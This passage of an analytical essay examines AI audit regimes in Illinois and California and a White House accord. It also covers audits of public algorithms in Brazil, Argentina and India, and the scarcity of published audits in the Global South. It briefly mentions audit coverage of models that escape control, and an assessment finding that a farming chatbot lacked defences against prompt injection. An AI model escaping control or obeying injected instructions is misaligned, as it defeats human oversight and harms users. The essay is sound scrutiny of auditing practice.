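Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The state can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires independent audits about as strict as its own and meets certain other conditions. A candidate is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary.

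### California's rules for auditors

The "new audit requirements" in California that Fox-Sowell (2026) refers to in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* apply to auditors. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to have an audit or hire a verification organisation. California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither new law requires them to have outsiders check those frameworks.

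Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as a verification organisation. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency will consider each applicant's expertise, independence and conflicts of interest. A verification organisation can charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must draw up procedures for suspending organisations, for example over conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

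AB 1405 has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. They apply to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can't evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign someone to audit a company that employed that person in a relevant role during the previous 12 months. Individual auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it.

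An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law omits this ban and has a cooling-off period only for people who move from the company to the auditor.

The auditor must tell the client about any important gaps in its evidence or access, and must keep the evidence for its conclusions for ten years. These requirements would make a later check easier than in Illinois. But the report goes to the client and the law doesn't require anybody to publish it, so other readers may never find out whether the auditor saw the model.

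These laws will matter more if later ones require audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She predicted that other states, and possibly Congress, would follow California.

### The White House accord

The accord has the earliest deadline but the least detail. Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board would then review the internal and external auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text raises the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

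The original accord had no dates. In early December the companies agreed some with the federal task force on AI, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
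- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor is supposed to check. That could be useful if companies let their auditors criticise the drafts. But an auditor that helps write a standard and then certifies compliance with it is partly checking its own work, which California's law would forbid in the audits it covers. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

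Under the reported commitments, each company sets its own controls, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. The commitments don't involve the companies checking one another, although Trump told reporters that they would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). A good auditor could tell directors things that managers had not, but the public might learn nothing. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House was also keeping secret a separate federal framework for vetting frontier models before release, and had shared it only with selected companies.

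In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. Fortune introduces the article by asking who audits the AI auditors, which is a fair question, since the companies can choose their own auditors. But Fortune also discloses that Avani Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance services. A rule that only accredited firms could do the audits would probably bring Schellman customers.

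### Whether standards and methods are ready

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. At a hearing on an earlier version of the bill, the Chamber's representative warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's summary. The head of the Transparency Coalition replied that business depends on audited financial statements, and called the bill "a good first step".

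The Chamber is right about the standards. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The phrase comes from accounting, which has such standards, but nobody has agreed on any for frontier AI safety. AB 1405 is more realistic because it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no commission. The agency will consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies know the technology well, but they will help identify the standards for judging their own products.

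But waiting for good standards could take a long time, since auditors and regulators develop them partly by doing audits. A register would at least show who is doing the audits and which standards they apply, and AB 1405 also lets people report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The timetable makes this harder, because the first audits in Illinois may begin on the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due, a year before California's register has to open.

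Methods are a harder problem than professional rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but points out that researchers still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to. It is also hard to predict how people will use a general-purpose model, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

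The Illinois audit avoids much of this difficulty because it mainly checks whether a company followed its procedures. An auditor can establish that a company ran the test it promised even if nobody knows whether the test is any good. The audit is therefore practical now, but a clean report is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the tests as well, and call for research and pilot audits to make the two highest assurance levels possible.

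### Whether an audit could shield the company

An audit can also harm the public if it makes a company look safer than it is or protects it in court. Concern about legal protection was strongest over the 2025 version of SB 813. Under that version, private organisations would have certified that a developer exercised "heightened care" to prevent injuries and property damage, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. Such a certificate would have been very useful to a company defending itself against a negligence claim.

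The final law is much weaker on this point. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can give the audit some weight and still find against the company. The Illinois Act also leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact, even if the audit report is good. Either kind of audit could still improve a company's reputation more than the evidence justifies, particularly if readers see only a short summary.

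The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes how outside assessment can fail. Its warnings imply that, for assessment to succeed, assessors must examine the most important ways harm occurs and the harms that affect people most, and the system must protect the public more than it protects AI companies. The organisation cites New York City's hiring law as an example of a scope too narrow to change what employers do.

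The Illinois audit does fairly well on the first condition because it covers internal use and models that escape control. It does worse on the second because most people are more likely to encounter an ordinary error or unfair decision than a billion-dollar catastrophe. Whether it meets the third will depend on which auditors the companies pick and how much they redact. The accord is hard to judge on the first two conditions because each company decides what its controls cover. It does poorly on the third because no outsider can enforce it.

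### Who will be allowed to audit

Stricter rules can keep out bad auditors, but they can also leave the work to a few established firms. California has chosen fairly light entry requirements. To register, an auditor must pay a fee, describe its services and disclose its standards and any certificates, but it doesn't have to pass an exam. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, and registration isn't a state endorsement. Industry associations, including TechCA, still opposed the 2025 version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

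AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules and most of its reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, but their licences don't show that they understand frontier models. The exemption could help large accounting firms dominate this market, as they did in the first round of European platform audits.

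In Illinois, an auditor needs no licence but must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. A large firm could meet this requirement by hiring a few specialists. A small group of specialists could also meet it, but might struggle to pay for legal advice and secure facilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and joint teams for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. They also propose tiered accreditation, which would let a firm qualify for one kind of work without qualifying for all.

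There is probably a greater shortage of qualified people than of auditing firms. Few companies are large enough for the Illinois Act to cover, so a handful of competent teams could do all the yearly audits. But many people with the right skills work for the developers, and long cooling-off periods would delay their move into auditing. California's 12-month period seems a reasonable compromise.

Journalists and academics who test AI products from outside probably don't have to register. A study like Gender Shades measures a product's outputs, while AB 1405 covers audits of internal controls and processes. It is less clear whether AB 1405 covers a researcher who tests if a company's safeguards meet a California law. If the agency required such researchers to register, a rule meant to improve paid audits would also burden people no company had hired.

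## Audits of public systems in Latin America and India

Outsiders have examined a few of the AI systems that hospitals, ministries and police forces run in Latin America and India. These systems are much smaller than the frontier models built by the few companies that the American laws of 2026 concern. A development bank commissioned and published one audit, while the institutions behind two others didn't release the reports. A university laboratory worked from a developer's online description of its method. A judge in Buenos Aires had the police seize a system's data. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International asked for access and didn't get it.

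### Robot Laura

Eticas audited Robot Laura for the Inter-American Development Bank. By 2021, the program had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics. The full report is the bank's *Robô Laura* (2021). Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no other fully published second-party audit of a deployed AI system in Latin America.

The company trained its general model on about 121,000 hospital visits at six hospitals. The model predicts death in hospital from vital signs, sex, age, room, ward and length of stay. The training data stop 12 hours before the outcome, which limits the kind of timing problem that made Epic's sepsis predictor look better than it was. A hospital with five years of records gets its own version of the model, and the others use the general one. In both cases, local medical staff choose the score above which a patient counts as high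 risk.

In the qualitative part of the audit, Eticas found the screens clear, but hospitals used them unevenly and doctors seldom interacted with them. Not all staff learned about the model's limits in their training. The system identified patients by bed number, so someone with other hospital data could fairly easily work out who they were. Eticas recommended stricter log-ins, encryption and a record of who had viewed which data. Much of the evidence about how staff used the system came from interviews with the company's own technical team and managers, and from its informal surveys.

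For the statistical part of the audit, the company supplied 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil, all from 2020. Each record included the patient's sex, age, ward, score, prediction and outcome, so the auditors had grey-box access. They excluded seven patients under 18 and compared the predictions for the rest with their actual outcomes.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Deaths flagged | False alarms | Alerts that were right |
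|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 143 | 20 | 19 | 9 | 68% |
| Women 18–39 | 217 | 12 | 11 | 17 | 39% |
| Men 40–59 | 396 | 60 | 58 | 44 | 57% |
| Women 40–59 | 606 | 52 | 48 | 66 | 42% |
| Men 60 and over | 807 | 155 | 146 | 144 | 50% |
| Women 60 and over | 698 | 122 | 116 | 140 | 45% |
| All | 2,867 | 421 | 398 | 420 | 49% |

The system flagged 95% of the patients who died, and about half of its alerts were false. A low alert threshold produces this pattern. The report says the predicted death rate was twice the real rate for men and three times the real rate for women, but its own figures give ratios of 1.8 and 2.1.

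Some alerts counted as false alarms may have prevented deaths, because the hospital was using the system and staff could have treated patients after seeing an alert. The Michigan researchers avoided this problem by leaving out hospital stays with live alerts.

### The warning about younger women

Eticas's most specific recommendation was to warn hospital staff that the system underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39. The evidence for this is very weak. The system missed one of 12 deaths among these women (8.3%) and one of 20 among men of the same age (5.0%). Eticas compared each group with men of 60 and over, whose rate was 5.8%, and got a ratio of 1.43 for the younger women, outside the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that it treated as acceptable. But if the system had flagged that one patient, the younger women would have had the lowest miss rate of any group. For women aged 40 to 59, the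 system missed four of 52 deaths, compared with two of 60 for men, a difference that could also easily be chance.

Only 39% of the alerts for younger women were correct, which suggests that the system overestimates their risk, although the report also cites this figure as a sign that it underestimates it. A low share of correct alerts means many false alarms, and the system predicted death for 12.9% of these women when 5.5% died. The share differs from men's partly because fewer young women die. The report's more general conclusion, that the system predicts less well for younger women, is easier to defend but needs a larger sample. Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeated the claim of underestimation in 2026 without giving the number of deaths behind it.

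The audit tested only for differences by sex and age. The records contained nothing about race or income, although the report cites research in which similar systems served poor or non-white patients worse. The audit covered one of 40 hospitals, during a pandemic year, and version 1.0 of the software, from 2017. Eticas agreed the scope with the bank and shared its plan with the company.

The Inter-American Development Bank was not neutral when it commissioned the audit. In July 2020 it had approved a $160,000 project, described on its page *Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for a screening tool apparently from the same company. In a blog post about algorithmic audits, the bank called Laura "without doubt" a world pioneer in the use of AI in health care. However, it published the criticisms in enough detail for readers to find the mistakes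 in them.

### Two audits that nobody released

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for the risk that someone is violating their rights. Eticas did the audit for the ministry in charge of family policy, at the prompting of the international institution that had funded the system. It delivered the report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard have since summarised the report without naming the country or the institutions, because Eticas signed a confidentiality agreement.

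The model combines 280 variables from seven government sources, including school, census and criminal records. Every month, local childhood offices in pilot areas get lists of the children whose scores are in the top 5%. Officials describe the score as a child's risk of harm, but the model predicts only whether the child will enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. The developers had tried five possible targets and kept this one because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, for example because the programme is full or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore gives high scores to children who resemble the agency's past cases.

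The developers reported an AUC of 0.94. At the threshold in use, the model flagged 73% of the children who later entered a programme. Eticas recommended telling caseworkers the 73% figure, so that they wouldn't ignore an unflagged child because they thought the system was "94% accurate".

The audit also found that children who were citizens received high-risk scores 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom lack the identity number that would put them in the government's data. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency received high-risk scores almost nine times as often as other children. The model used 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. Scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, so Eticas concluded that, in practice, the model detected poverty.

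Eticas had publicly predicted this last result when the government announced the system, which makes it more important for readers to see the full analysis, but they can't. At least one point is also unclear. According to the summary, the developers excluded 16- and 17-year-olds from both the training and the test data, yet it includes a test-data figure for children aged 14 to 17. That figure may cover only the 14- and 15-year-olds. The full report would presumably clarify this.

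Even less is public about the other unreleased audit. In 2020 and 2021, Eticas examined an algorithm that a national employment service in Latin America used to match job seekers with vacancies. Eticas had the full registration and matching records for 2018 to 2020, covering more than 25,000 people, and looked at bias, explainability and accountability. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the audit's scope, but their review of the evidence doesn't include its findings.

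### Publication as the commissioner's choice

The same firm carried out all three audits within about two years, and the commissioners decided what to make public. Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider the child-welfare audit more alarming than the one of Robot Laura, but they don't say why the institutions withheld it. Three audits are too few to show that commissioners tend to withhold bad results, though nothing in the arrangement would have stopped them from doing so. Outsiders can't tell whether the ministry adopted any of the recommendations, and Eticas assumes that the system is still scoring children.

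The paper proposes guaranteeing publication in the contract, before there are any findings to suppress. The contract between pymetrics and Northeastern University shows that this can work, since it let the researchers publish everything except trade secrets after a 30-day wait. A ministry that fears a bad result might refuse an audit on those terms. A funder can discourage refusal by making its money conditional on accepting them. In the child-welfare case, however, the funder had asked for the inspection and the report still wasn't published, so the funder also has to bind itself to publication.

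### The teenage pregnancy predictor in Salta

In March 2018, the province of Salta in northern Argentina and Microsoft presented a project to predict which children would drop out of school and which girls would become pregnant. The next month, the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the technology could give the name and address of a girl who was "86% predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy, five or six years in advance. El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas* reported that little was known about how the province had built the programme.

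The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined the pregnancy-prediction system using a description of its method that a Microsoft employee had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, with thanks to Microsoft and the provincial ministry. The laboratory's analysis, *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), which the AI Incident Database has republished in English, identifies three problems. The researchers had no contract with the province or Microsoft, so this was a third-party audit.

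The first problem is that the test data contained near-copies of the training data. Developers normally measure a model's accuracy on records set aside before training, because a model can memorise the records it was trained on. In Salta, the data included far fewer girls who had been pregnant than girls who had not, so the developer balanced the two groups with SMOTE, a common technique that adds artificial records closely resembling real ones from the rarer group. But the developer did this before separating the training data from the test data.

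An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 girls out of 1,000 have been pregnant. The developer adds eight near-copies of each of the 100, so that there are now 900 records in each group, and then picks 20% of all the records at random for the test. Each pregnancy record belongs to a family of nine that are almost identical. For a test record to have no relative in the training data, all eight of the others would also have to land in the test:

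chance of no relative in the training data = 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000

A model that had only memorised the girls in its training data would therefore classify almost every pregnancy record in the test correctly. The correct order is to set aside the records of 200 real girls first, about 20 of whom have been pregnant, and then make copies only from the other 800. Memorisation would then not help the model classify those 20.

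The wrong order also makes pregnancies half of the test records, instead of the real 10% in this example, so the test would show too few false alarms even for a model that had learned something useful. The developers claimed that their predictions were correct 98.2% of the time, according to a WIRED article republished by the AI Incident Database. The laboratory concluded that nobody could know the true accuracy. Another reader had independently reported a very similar mistake on the GitHub page.

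The second problem is that families often hide teenage pregnancies, and some end in clandestine abortions, so the data probably include more of the pregnancies in some parts of society than in others. The third is that the survey asked whether a girl was pregnant at the time or had been before. A model trained on it could at best tell which girls had already been pregnant, even if the data were complete and the test clean, because predicting a pregnancy five years ahead requires data collected five years earlier. According to the WIRED article, the database also recorded ethnicity and living conditions but nothing about access to contraception or sex education, both of which the province could have improved.

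The laboratory found these errors using only a public document. Its researchers couldn't run the province's software, and they relied on press reports and the developer's acknowledgements to link the document to the system in use. Their analysis refutes the published accuracy claim, but it can't show how officials used the predictions or what happened to the girls.

### A court-ordered examination in Buenos Aires

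In 2019, the city of Buenos Aires began using facial recognition to find fugitives. The system checked the faces of people passing some 300 cameras against CONARC, a national list of wanted people with roughly 40,000 names, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. When it found a match, it alerted the police, who stopped the person.

The Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA), a civil society group, sued in 2020, and the human rights organisation CELS later joined the case. The trial court's ruling, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2022), describes the investigation by the first judge, Roberto Gallardo. He had the police monitoring centre inspected and asked national agencies for their records. In April 2022 he suspended the system and ordered the airport security police to seize its data for an expert examination.

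The law allowed the city to search only for people on the CONARC list or named in a court order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* summarises what the court found:

- The system held 15,459 search records about people who were not on the list.
- Someone had manually erased at least 356 records, so nobody could check whether those searches were legal.
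- Seventeen "admin" accounts, whose users the court could not identify, had unrestricted access and could alter or delete data.

The city had also requested biometric data from the national identity registry about 9.4 million times. These requests are weaker evidence of how the cameras were used than the 15,459 records, which come from the system itself. A request to the registry doesn't show that the system then searched for that person. The city had told the court that the process was fully automatic and left no room for arbitrary human decisions, which is hard to reconcile with manual deletions.

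The city also said the system had caused no wrongful detentions and blamed any mistakes on the national list. But the city's Public Defender had documented wrongful detentions, and the court described cases in which police held people for one to three hours. In several cases the software had recognised the right person, but the warrant was invalid or had expired. Eight officers arrested one woman at a railway station over a warrant that had lapsed years before. A laboratory test of the software would have counted these matches as correct.

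ODIA's own accuracy figure is less reliable. ODIA divided 1,648 people brought before the courts by 3,059 alerts and got an effectiveness of 54%. According to the plaintiffs, the city had repeatedly given figures of 92% or more. But the count of people ran to the end of October 2019 and the count of alerts only to mid-August, so if both counts are right, the true share was probably lower than 54%.

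La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reports that in July the city's highest court accepted the government's challenge to Gallardo, the judge who had ordered the examination, and removed him from the case before he could rule. His removal is some reason to scrutinize how he ran the inquiry, but his replacement, Elena Liberatori, relied on its results that September when she ruled that the way the city had used the system was unconstitutional. An appeals court upheld her decision in April 2023. City authorities still denied the abuses a year later.

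No other auditor in these cases had this kind of access, because police could seize the data without the city's agreement. Neither the city nor the software's maker chose the questions. But the examination mostly concerned how people had used the system. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) notes that the software was proprietary and had not been independently audited. Costa's *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* discusses the tension between trade secrets and the public interest when the plaintiffs sought testimony about the software.

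The appeals court therefore also required the city to investigate, before restarting the system, whether it affects people differently depending on their personal characteristics, according to CELS's account of the ruling, *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023). The two sides then couldn't agree on how to do an audit. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that in February 2024 the court kept the system off for that reason and told them to work out an institutional framework and a budget. The system was still suspended in August 2026. But the ruling binds only the city, and similar systems have been spreading in other parts of Argentina, Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025) reports.

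### A refusal in Telangana

Amnesty International also tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the government of Telangana uses for *entity resolution*, which means deciding which records in different databases belong to the same person. Such software can wrongly merge the records of two people or fail to connect two records of one person. To measure how often either happens, an auditor needs the matches and a reliable way to check them.

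Amnesty didn't get access to the system. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, it instead published its methodology and human rights findings in 2024. Another auditor could apply the method if the government ever opens the system, and the findings can show what is at stake for people's rights, but neither can show how often the system makes errors. The refusal of access also isn't evidence that the system works badly, just as a missing audit in New York doesn't show that an employer broke the law.

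Auditors who cannot inspect a system can sometimes study what happens to the people it affects. LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment guarantee, which the government routes using Aadhaar, the national identity number. It documented delayed and rejected payments by caste. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who also describe this work, argue that evaluators usually need data on outcomes more than they need a model's weights. Their argument fits payment systems, where late or rejected payments leave a record, but is harder to apply to wrongly merged identities if only the government can see the merged file.

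### Four recurring faults

Galdon Clavell and Magaard report four faults that recur across Eticas's work in these regions. Their most detailed evidence for each fault comes from the unreleased child-welfare audit, which nobody else can check. The published reports contain stronger evidence for some of the faults than for others.

| Fault | In the child-welfare audit | In published reports |
|---|---|---|
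| Developers choose a target because a model can predict it | Separation from the family stood in for harm | Targets that don't match the claim, but no evidence of why developers chose them |
| Accuracy claims collapse once prevalence is counted | AUC of 0.94, but 73% of cases caught | Half of Robot Laura's alerts were false |
| Models score people unlike any in their training data | Children of 16 and 17, and those without data on their parents | Robot Laura's general model, in a weaker form |
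| Bias survives the removal of protected attributes | Indigenous children got higher scores | None |

Developers can easily commit the first fault in good faith, because they can only train a model on recorded outcomes. Robot Laura's makers say it detects deterioration, but it predicts death, so a patient who nearly dies and recovers counts as someone who was never at risk. The Robot Laura report also cites an American study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were. At a given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white ones. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

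Eticas's explanation of the second fault is partly wrong. It says the AUC of 0.94 is inflated because separations are rare, at about 3 in every 1,000 children, but rarity doesn't change the AUC or the 73%. Rarity lowers the share of alerts that are right, as with Epic's sepsis predictor, and the summary leaves out that share. If the system flags 50 children in every 1,000 and catches 73% of the three who will enter a programme, only about 4% of its alerts are right. That low share supports Eticas's warning better than the number it chose, although some of the other flagged children may need help for different reasons.

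The third fault was clearest in the child-welfare system. Its developers had left two groups of children out of the training data, but the model still scored those children every month. In Brazil, hospitals without five years of records use a Robot Laura model trained on patients from six other hospitals in three states. Epic's sepsis predictor showed that such a model may do worse at a new hospital, but Eticas tested Robot Laura at only one hospital, so it could not tell whether this happens.

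The fourth fault arises because other variables can act as proxies for the one the developer removed. Suppose two municipalities have 1,000 children each. In the first, 800 are indigenous and the model predicts six separations per 1,000 children. In the second, 100 are indigenous and it predicts two. The model uses only each child's municipality, yet its average prediction is 5.6 per 1,000 for indigenous children and 2.7 for the others.

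A gap like this can appear even when the predictions are accurate. Indigenous children may face more danger, or officials may be quicker to take them from their families, and a model trained on past separations can't distinguish between these causes. In the real audit, other children got high-risk scores 0.78 times as often as indigenous children, just outside the range that Eticas accepted for Robot Laura. To find out whether the model treated indigenous children unfairly, the auditors would at least have to compare its errors for the two groups, and the summary doesn't include those figures. Removing indigenous status from the data makes that comparison harder, so Eticas recommended that the agency record it for evaluation but keep it out of the model.

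## How few audits are published outside wealthy countries, and why

Galdon Clavell and Magaard name six published audits for the entire Global South, which they define as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, where most of the world's people live. Three are the audits of Robot Laura, the Salta pregnancy predictor and the Buenos Aires cameras. The other three are the Indian studies of commercial face and speech software.

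Their headline figure from July 2026 is higher than six, at fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems over ten years, or "roughly ten to fifteen" on the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

### Checking the count

Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't say which databases, languages or search terms they used, so nobody can repeat their count. The cases they name also don't add up to that count.

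| Cases named | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Published audits | 6 | 6 |
| Finished audits that the commissioners never released | 2 | 8 |
| Published studies by outsiders who couldn't inspect the system | 3 | 11 |
| Short assessments of Chilean public systems by GobLab, a university laboratory | More than 12 | More than 23 |
| Assessments for the German development agency GIZ | 13 | More than 36 |

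Only the six in the first row are both published and audits under the paper's own definition. The two unreleased reports also meet that definition, bringing the total to eight, so a count of ten must include studies that were not full audits. The looser figure of "fewer than twenty" is correct only if each group of assessments counts as one case.

The authors also have a stake in finding few published audits. Eticas sells audits, Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (a footnote discloses this), and the paper asks funders to make audits compulsory. Eticas's own record looks more important if others have published little.

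The authors go against that interest, though, by declining to call any of Eticas's assessments for GIZ an audit. Between 2022 and 2026 Eticas assessed thirteen AI systems, ten of them at least partly in Sub-Saharan Africa. The systems include a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs in Uganda, and a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and India. The development teams shared code, training data and models, which is more than many auditors in wealthy countries get.

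For the coffee tool, Eticas recommended balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any release. The assessment of the farming chatbot found that its team had checked its answers carefully but had no organised defence against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the chatbot reads. It still seems right to leave these assessments out of a count of published audits, because most of the systems were at an early stage, GIZ's needs shaped the method, and the main publication is a guide to the method with worked examples.

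### Audits that the count misses

Sub-Saharan Africa has at least one published audit if audits of global platforms count. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) compared YouTube's search results in South Africa and the United States. For ten days in early 2023, automated accounts in three cities in each country ran 48 searches about Covid-19, such as "5g conspiracy", and collected 915,000 results. Across both countries, 31.55% of the top-ten results contained misinformation, and the South African accounts received significantly more misinformation than the American ones.

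The researchers worked at two universities in Seattle, and the paper mentions no contract with YouTube. They tested a named system in use and published the findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count the Indian studies of Amazon's and Microsoft's software, so it would be inconsistent for them to exclude a study of YouTube on the grounds that the product is commercial or foreign. Jung's team also cites earlier work of this kind, including a study of Covid-19 videos in 11 African languages.

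There are probably other omissions. A review of platform audits published by the end of 2024 lists one that focused on Indonesia and several that used data from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines for larger comparisons. Singapore, which is in Southeast Asia but wealthy, ran a pilot in 2025 that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 outside testing firms. Whether those tests belong in the count depends on how fully the participants published them.

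Outsiders have published very few audits of AI systems in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, and nobody seems to have found a full published audit of a government's system in any of them.

### Hundreds of algorithms and hundreds of firms

To show how much goes unexamined, Galdon Clavell and Magaard compare their count with 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America, a figure from Smart's *Algorithmic Discrimination in Latin American Welfare States* (2024) that is now out of date. Universidad de los Andes, in Colombia, has documented more than 1,000 AI systems in 27 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. Its *Repositories Report* (2025) lists 540 systems that serve other parts of government and 256 that deal with citizens, and finds that 54% of systems handle personal data.

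An inventory can include systems that a government has dropped or never switched on. For most of the 234 systems, the researchers who compiled the list couldn't find out whether the system was in use. But the region has three published audits, in the strict sense, of public or hospital systems, so the gap between systems and audits would still be large if most of the listed systems were inactive.

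The other comparison, with the United Kingdom, is misleading. The country has 524 firms that supply "AI assurance", meaning services and tools for checking whether AI is trustworthy, but only 84 specialise in it, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by DSIT, the British technology ministry. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms and 33 are companies that adopted AI and built assurance for themselves. Many sell advice, training or software. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market.

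A firm's existence also doesn't show that it has published anything. New York City offers a fairer comparison because published audits can be compared with published audits. The city's hiring law led to 116 of them in about 16 months, several times as many as the Global South count found in ten years, though many were poor.

Independent audits are scarce in rich countries too. In *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), a panel of 16 experts convened by the International Panel on the Information Environment concluded that current approaches rarely involve independent auditors anywhere.

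### Where platform auditors look

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) provides better evidence of the imbalance and documents its search in full. The title uses psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The researchers screened 3,590 papers from a large academic database, read 280 and kept 176 that audited platforms open to the public, such as search engines and social media.

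Of the 176 audits, 100 included the United States, 24 included Germany and 10 included the United Kingdom. Brazil appeared in five and India in three or four (the paper gives both numbers). Kenya, South Africa, Indonesia and the Philippines each appeared in one. English was a language of study in 132 audits, or 75.4% of those where language mattered. None studied Hindi, which has more than 600 million speakers. Ninety-six of the papers (54.55%) had at least one author who worked in the United States.

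Galdon Clavell and Magaard also credit this review with finding that 84% of audit studies used Western samples and that 65% of authors had Western affiliations. Urman and colleagues cite those figures as background from a different study, which analyzed papers from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Many FAccT papers aren't audits. This mistake doesn't change the direction of the evidence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard make another mistake when they write that fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York's law published an audit. The study they cite couldn't calculate that share because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

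The review could have missed some audits because its search terms were in English, although an additional search in five other European languages and Mandarin found none with original data. It also covers only academic papers, so it would miss a report by a court or a development bank.

Urman and colleagues chose public platforms partly because researchers anywhere can test them, and they argue that unequal access can't explain the skew. This is mostly convincing, since a researcher in Lagos can open YouTube as easily as one in Zurich, but it is less true for researchers studying a country from abroad. Jung and colleagues first tried sending YouTube false location coordinates, but found that it used their IP address instead. They then needed IP addresses in Johannesburg, Durban and Cape Town. Amazon's cloud service had only one African location, and all but one of the companies that rent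 out addresses were too expensive or didn't cover the cities. Researchers in South Africa would already have had a local address. This obstacle matters because most platform auditors work in the United States or Europe.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

When Africans do take part in evaluating AI, someone else often controls the infrastructure. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues distinguished two kinds of power over an evaluation. *Design authority* is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing power, data, funding and access to models that the tests depend on.

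Evaluators with full design authority set the rules of the whole exercise, while those with partial authority only contribute questions and translations under rules that others have set. Evaluators with full design authority but no infrastructure authority may be unable to rerun even an excellent test the next year.

The researchers looked for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, read 47 closely and kept twelve projects. Most of the twelve test models or benchmarks rather than deployed systems, so they add little to the count of audits, but they do show who can and can't run a test.

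| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
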